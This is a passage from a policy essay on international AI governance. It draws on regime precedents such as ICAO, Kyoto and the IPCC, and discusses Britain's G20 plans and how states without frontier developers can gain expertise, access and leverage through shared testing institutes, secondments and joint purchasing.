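Governments can combine these designs. The United States and China could run the channel and promise to pass warnings to any country in danger, while the club tests models and the UN Panel assesses the evidence for everyone. If countries outside the two powers have to start with one design, the club looks like their best choice, because they can build it themselves and it gives them some influence over developers.

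### Regimes that began without a major power

The Soviet Union stayed away from the 1944 conference that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and joined only in 1970. By then, nearly every other country followed ICAO's rules, and the Soviet airline Aeroflot was expanding abroad. The Soviet Union lost more by staying out as more countries used the rules.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had the opposite problem. It limited the emissions of developed countries, but the United States never ratified it and China, as a developing country, had no limit. Most countries with targets met them, yet global emissions kept rising. Other countries' efforts gave an outsider little reason to join, because it could enjoy any benefit to the climate without paying for it.

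AI test methods resemble aviation rules, because a company gains from a test that many markets accept. A developer not bound by limits on training could get ahead while others held back, which makes those limits more like the Kyoto Protocol's emissions limits. A body that only some countries join should therefore begin with test methods and incident reports, and leave limits on training until the main developers' governments take part.

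A treaty can also change the behaviour of countries that never join it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States still used almost none for decades, although it also had military reasons not to use them and had stopped exporting them before the treaty. But in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states then left the treaty because they feared Russia. A norm that holds in calm years may fail when governments feel threatened, and a norm on AI could easily fail in the same way.

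### Regimes with rivals inside

The closest precedent for joint scientific work between rivals is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. American, Soviet and other scientific organisations founded it in 1972 to study problems that both sides of the Cold War shared. The Reagan administration ended US government support in the early 1980s, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership. The institute later built a computer model of acid rain that European governments used in 1994 to negotiate cuts in sulphur pollution.

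An AI body could copy this by letting academies join as well as governments, so that scientists could stay if their government left. This arrangement would work for assessments and research on test methods, but an academy can't promise access to a company's unreleased model.

Rivals can also agree quickly on warnings after an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union, China and other countries signed a new convention that requires countries to report the time, place and nature of nuclear accidents that could affect others. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but countries may report those voluntarily.

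An AI convention could likewise require countries to report civilian incidents and let them choose whether to report military ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July did far less damage than Chernobyl, which may be why governments have so far responded with calls and dialogues instead of a treaty. They could at least draft the convention now, to have a text ready if something worse happens.

### Britain's G20 plan

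Britain has the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc reports. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union, so an agreement there would cover most frontier developers. But if the other 100 or more countries had no say, the G20 would be close to the narrow group that China complains about.

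The current G20 text gives Britain little to build on. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), reproduced by the G20 Research Group, came out of a September meeting in North Carolina and opens with productivity and industrial growth. The declaration from February's India summit likewise stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk considers close to the Trump administration's position.

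The G20 normally decides by consensus, so Trump could block limits on frontier models. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could also seek an agreement without the United States, but it would then be an agreement among only some members, issued in the G20's name.

The London summit of April 2009 is a better precedent. G20 leaders turned a small forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board and brought in China and other large economies. The board has no treaty and can't give orders to banks, but its members agree on standards and review one another's progress. It had an easier start than an AI body would, because the financial crisis had already hurt its members and the United States supported it.

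Britain should aim for common formats for incident forms and test reports. The United States has already accepted the idea of incident alerts in its talks with China and of minimum standards in its accord with companies. China has asked for shared technical standards. An agreement on formats would be less ambitious than what Burnham promised, but evaluators could start using it the next day. Britain could also invite Norway, which is not a G20 member. In their November statement, published by the Cabinet Office, the two countries said they would look for ways to make their international initiatives support each other.

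### Companies that sign without their governments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November, although the US government didn't. Similarly, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had joined the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul in 2024, although China's government didn't join the Seoul Declaration. Some people therefore argue that an international body should recruit companies, which can sign in weeks, and worry less about governments.

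Promises from companies work for things a company can do by itself, such as publishing test results in a common format. They don't work for access, because the company's government can interfere, as the US government did twice in 2026. Companies can also change their minds when a rival gets ahead, so public buyers should write promises such as incident reporting into their contracts.

### Signs of growing or shrinking influence

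The share of each year's new frontier models that a partial body's evaluators test before release is a better guide to its influence than its number of members, because countries may join without committing to anything. If the evaluators tested eight of 12 models last year and only four of 12 this year, the body is losing influence even if ten more countries have joined.

The body is also gaining influence if outsiders adopt its test format voluntarily, for example if the auditors that American companies hire under the White House accord use it or Chinese developers publish results in it. Opposition from a powerful government may be a good sign too, since governments rarely lobby against a body that nobody uses.

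It is a bad sign if members start making private deals with developers for early access, because they will then have less reason to share what they learn. It is also a bad sign if ministries send junior officials who have no authority to agree to anything. The body is in serious trouble if its members learn about the next major incident from the news before the body tells them.

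## Giving states without frontier developers a real part

Most members of any international AI body will have no frontier developer at home, but a country needs far less computing power to test a model than to train one. News coverage of the UN Panel's first report made these members' position sound hopeless, reporting that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, but that figure is less reliable than it sounds.

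### Where the 90% comes from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 "largest-known" AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) added the two shares and described the total as the compute that trains the most capable systems, which the UN Panel had not claimed. Clusters also run finished models for customers, and research by Epoch AI shows that specialised frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

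Even "500 largest-known" slightly overstates what the Panel's source found. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and other public records for AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, and found about 500. They estimate that these make up 10–20% of the world's capacity, but think the overall distribution is broadly representative. They counted machines by location, not by user, so a machine in Virginia counts as American even if a firm in Nairobi rents it. The search probably missed many Chinese machines, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound.

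Two newer estimates from Epoch AI use other methods. *Geopolitics of AI* reports where chips ended up, based largely on customs records. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them, leaving out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
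| Where AI computing power since 2022 ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership of leading AI chips, end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

The American share hardly changes, but China's varies by a factor of three. On the first two measures, all other countries together hold 10% to 18%. They are a long way behind by any measure, though "90%" is too exact.

### A seat, and what else a state needs

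A state can take part in international review in four ways. It can have a *seat*, the right to attend, speak and perhaps vote. It can have *expertise*, meaning people who can tell a good test from a bad one. It can have *access to trusted results*, including some too sensitive to publish. And it can have *leverage*, so that a developer changes something when the state objects.

Suppose a new model is good at imitating messages from mobile-money services, which many East Africans use instead of banks. A Tanzanian delegate with a seat on the international review body can ask it to test for this. She also needs expertise to notice that the testers used an American payment app, access to the results to learn how often the model wrote a convincing scam in Swahili, and leverage to get the developer to fix the problem before release. If she has only the seat, she may not learn about the scams until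 people report losing money.

The UN Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The Panel's regional balance rules help with representation, but it finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Conversely, Taiwan has no seat at the UN, even though its company TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

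Kenya and Singapore both belong to the UN's bloc of 134 developing countries and have seats in the Network. Singapore also has technical expertise. It has run models in every joint exercise and led the one on agents with the United Kingdom and Japan, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Its institute also wrote a paper for the Network on testing a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it. Through this work, Singapore found a fault in its own maths test and gained a large say in methods that other institutes will use. It still has little leverage over developers, because they could manage without a market of six million people.

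Kenya's part is much smaller. It has no formal institute, according to *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned online directory, and no documented runs in the joint exercises. But the Network has tested models in Swahili, and Kenya is the only member where the language is widely spoken, so its graders can catch mistakes the other members would miss. Kenya has gained a voice in the Network's guidance, some evidence on how models behave in one of its own languages, and contacts at nine better-funded institutes. These are worth having, but they don't give it influence over developers. NIST (2026) says the American centre will use the Network to advocate for US interests. Kenya can also use it to advocate for its own interests, but it has much less to bargain with.

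### Who does the work in the IPCC and ISO

The IPCC has tried for decades to involve more scientists from poorer countries. It says 51% of the 664 experts it chose for its seventh assessment come from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% of 721 in the sixth.

Half of the IPCC's seventh-assessment authors are citizens of countries in the global South, but only 42% work at institutions there, according to Tandon (2025) in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. Tandon counts China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as part of the South. Africa has about 70 authors, while Britain alone has 59. For the sixth assessment, Standring found in *Participant Diversity* that only 14% of authors came from countries the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. About half the world's people live in those countries.

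Standring describes barriers both to being selected and to taking part afterwards. The national offices that forward nominations may filter out scientists who disagree with government policy. Those who are selected need money to travel, an internet connection good enough for online meetings, and colleagues who let them speak. People who work in a second language have a harder time at both stages. Some scientists told Carbon Brief that it is easier to apply through a university in the North, which raises the number of participants with Southern citizenship without strengthening any institution in the South.

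Political posts have been easier to share than scientific ones. IPCC chair Jim Skea said in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) that nearly two-thirds of the panel's elected Bureau come from developing countries, and he named the quality of participation as a priority. But *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* found that the growing diversity of author teams was only partly reflected among senior authors. An AI body could have the same problem if, for example, it had a Kenyan vice-chair but engineers in London and Singapore designed every test.

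At ISO, the gap between membership and participation is wider. ISO says about 75% of its members are from developing countries. But the World Bank's *Who Writes the Rules?* reports that high-income countries take part in 228 standards committees on average, and low-income countries in far fewer. An older survey, Morikawa and Morrison's *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, also found developing countries under-represented. In one of the largest committees, it found that even ordinary companies were under-represented compared with the "standards industry". A poor country that stays away may therefore leave the drafting to people who make their living from standards.

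China shows that a latecomer can change this. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) found that China had become the most active participant in ISO and the IEC, and had increased its leadership posts on their technical committees between five and 17 times. This took China decades and many engineers. Rwanda or Nepal can't do that across hundreds of committees, but either could keep sending the same well-prepared person to the SC 42 group that works on testing.

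### A shared testing institute

For most low-income states, a national institute would be too small to be useful. A staff of five can't cover cybersecurity, health, fraud and several languages. Small Caribbean states had a similar problem with medicines, and now share an office that reviews drugs larger regulators have already approved. The UN Panel suggests regional AI institutes as well as national ones.

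Suppose ten neighbouring states set up an institute with 25 staff. The figures for chips and power below come from Pilz and colleagues' estimates for xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, or $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The other prices and quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 × $120,000, including overheads | $3.00 million |
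| Chips | 64 × $35,000, spread over four years | $0.56 million |
| Electricity | 64 × 1.5 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.15 | $0.13 million |
| Fees for using commercial models | Lump sum | $0.50 million |
| Translation and human grading | Four rounds in ten languages | $0.24 million |
| Travel | 60 trips × $4,000 | $0.24 million |
| Offices and security | Lump sum | $0.50 million |
| Reserve | 15% of the above | $0.78 million |
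| **Total** | | **$5.95 million** |

The grading cost is based on 700 prompts per round, about as many as the Network used in its second exercise. It assumes that two models answer each prompt and two people grade each answer, at five minutes an answer and $20 an hour.

Equal shares would be about $600,000 per state, though the poorest should pay less. The total looks realistic compared with funding for Canada's institute, which the directory lists as C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year.

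The institute's total cost depends much more on salaries than on chip prices. A small buyer would pay more per chip than xAI did, but doubling the price would add only about $0.6 million. If the institute had to pay $300,000 per person to keep its engineers from joining AI companies, the total would rise to about $11 million. The founders should settle the pay scale before they order hardware.

With 64 chips, the institute could run and lightly retrain models that are free to download, including the leading Chinese ones. It could not train a frontier model, and it would still depend on the developers for unreleased American models. It would give its members expertise and results of their own, but little leverage. It needs protection from its host state, so the director should come from another member state, and the other nine members should be able to move the institute if the host interferes.

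### Cheaper ways to build expertise

States that can't agree on an institute could start with secondments. At the same assumed salary, ten engineers could spend a year at institutes in Singapore or London for $1.2 million plus living costs. The IPCC has a comparable scheme, in which 57 early-career "chapter scientists" support the author teams. According to ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, the organisers expect some of these scientists to become lead authors. An AI scheme should let visitors run tests themselves instead of watching. It should also require them to work in their home countries for two years afterwards, because AI companies may otherwise use the scheme to recruit staff.

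Funding delegates costs even less. ISO sponsors members from the least developed countries to attend more committee meetings. This helps people attend, but it doesn't give them time to read a 90-page draft beforehand. Paying half of one expert's salary for three years would be better than buying plane tickets for six officials.

With shared tools, newcomers don't each have to write the same software. The Network's guidance is free on the Singapore institute's website, and Britain's institute has released an engineering playbook, according to AISI. But the guidance is written for staff who can debug an evaluation, so shared tools are most useful to a country that already has one or two secondees back from their placements.

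States without frontier developers can help everyone else by testing AI systems in their own languages and settings. A team in Nairobi is better placed than one in San Francisco to find out whether a clinic's chatbot responds correctly when a local mother describes her child's fever in her own words. Safeguards are often weaker outside English, and the UN Panel notes that they may not fit local patterns of misuse. More than 7,000 languages exist, and the Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them have the data and other foundations for AI systems to include them.

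States that contribute such tests could also get access to other results. Evaluators have to keep dangerous details out of their public reports, so someone has to decide which governments see them. The Network could promise each contributing state confidential warnings about risks to its own hospitals, banks or power grid.

The Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed could pay for all this. Donors may prefer to fund computing power, because a data centre is more visible than a testing team. But $30 million would run five shared institutes for a year, while at Colossus prices it would buy only about 860 chips, less than half a percent of that machine.

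### Buying together

None of these routes gives a state much leverage. Poorer states could gain more by buying AI together. Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines through a shared fund since the late 1970s, which lets small countries pay the same price as large ones. If 20 health ministries each planned to spend $2 million a year on AI, they could negotiate a joint contract worth $40 million a year. They could demand test results in their patients' languages, prompt reports of incidents, and a backup model in case a foreign government orders a cut-off like the one in June 2026.

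A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could ignore a $40 million contract, but a smaller company that adapts open models probably wouldn't. Joint buying therefore gives states more control over the AI used in their clinics than over frontier models.

Joint market access might interest the larger developers more, if states offer it as a convenience. If all 55 members of the African Union accepted one regional test, a company could do it once instead of preparing for dozens of national rules. A threat to ban the company would be less convincing, because people could still reach many models over the internet and the countries would lose a tool they need.

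### Middle powers and their partnerships

Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands have no frontier developer either, but they can pay for their own institutes, and some control things that developers need. The UN Panel notes that the Dutch company ASML has at least 80% of the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands reason to expect the US government to listen to it. Blocking exports would be a poor way to get one model tested, though, because it would hurt ASML and every chip buyer.

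Middle powers and low-income states also want different things. Middle powers hope to sell AI as well as use it, so a French or Canadian official may worry about how a strict test would affect Mistral or Cohere. A low-income state has no such company to protect and may care more about price and whether the model works in its schools. If one group of "non-frontier states" spoke for both, the middle powers would probably set its agenda, because they have the staff to write the papers.

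Some middle powers might prefer to build a frontier model together. The UN Panel thinks developing AI may take coalitions that pool money, data and energy. But Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion by 2030 if past trends continue. Even a rich coalition might struggle to keep up with that, though it can afford testing.

The most detailed partnership proposal is Dutch. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) suggests "trusted AI partnerships" with six elements: training and exchanges, help with regulation and auditing, applications for sectors such as farming, computing infrastructure, raw materials, and human-centred principles. Europe would develop products and a common position on governance with technologically advanced countries. Developing countries would get help with auditing and alternatives to the dominant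 American and Chinese models. The Dutch government has since published an international AI strategy that also promises new coalitions with like-minded countries.

The help with auditing is the most valuable part, because partners could keep using it if they later bought from another supplier. The Netherlands has practical things to share, including a public register of the algorithms its government uses. But the proposal is also an export plan. Its first step is to identify Europe's technological strengths, and partners' needs come third. It is meant to prevent dependence on one supplier, but it also promotes European models such as Mistral's. A partner could accept the training and ask for written guarantees that it may test the European products as strictly as any others and publish the results.

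Partnerships with the United States or China need the same conditions, because both countries want partners to use their technology. The September appeal led by Finland and Norway is more promising on this point, because it calls for trusted evaluation in every region without tying this to any purchase. Its middle-power signatories could show they mean it by paying for the first shared institute in a poorer region.

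### Too slow, or just for show?

People who want a small, fast body worry that wide participation will slow it down, and the IPCC's experience gives that worry some support. In the IPCC's long dispute over when to publish, some governments feared that a shorter timetable would make it harder for developing countries to take part, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

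However, an AI body doesn't have to copy the IPCC's rule that every government must agree. The UN Panel has a wide membership and still produced its first report in about three months, though with some slips. A body can set the deadline first and then pay for translation and extra staff so that poorer members can meet it. A small duty team can issue urgent warnings at once and answer to all the members afterwards.

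The opposite complaint is that wide participation is token. *Adverse Climate*, an essay drawing on IPCC authors' accounts of the sixth assessment, warns that celebrating diversity statistics can leave the same people in charge. The accounts can't show how common the problem was, but they fit Standring's warning that diversity can turn into box-ticking.

Leaving people out until they are fully qualified would make this worse, since many learn the work by doing it. One person involved in choosing IPCC authors made this argument for including researchers with shorter publication records. A newcomer shouldn't sign off alone on whether a model can help make a weapon, but can run part of the test alongside someone experienced and take over the next test.

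The body can make tokenism easier to spot by publishing what each member did during the year, including who designed a test, ran a model, led a drafting group or found an error that changed a result. Kenya is the Network member to watch. If it has run a model itself by the end of 2027, its membership is starting to lead to a larger role. If it is still only helping with Swahili, the other members should ask what it would need in order to do more, and pay for it.
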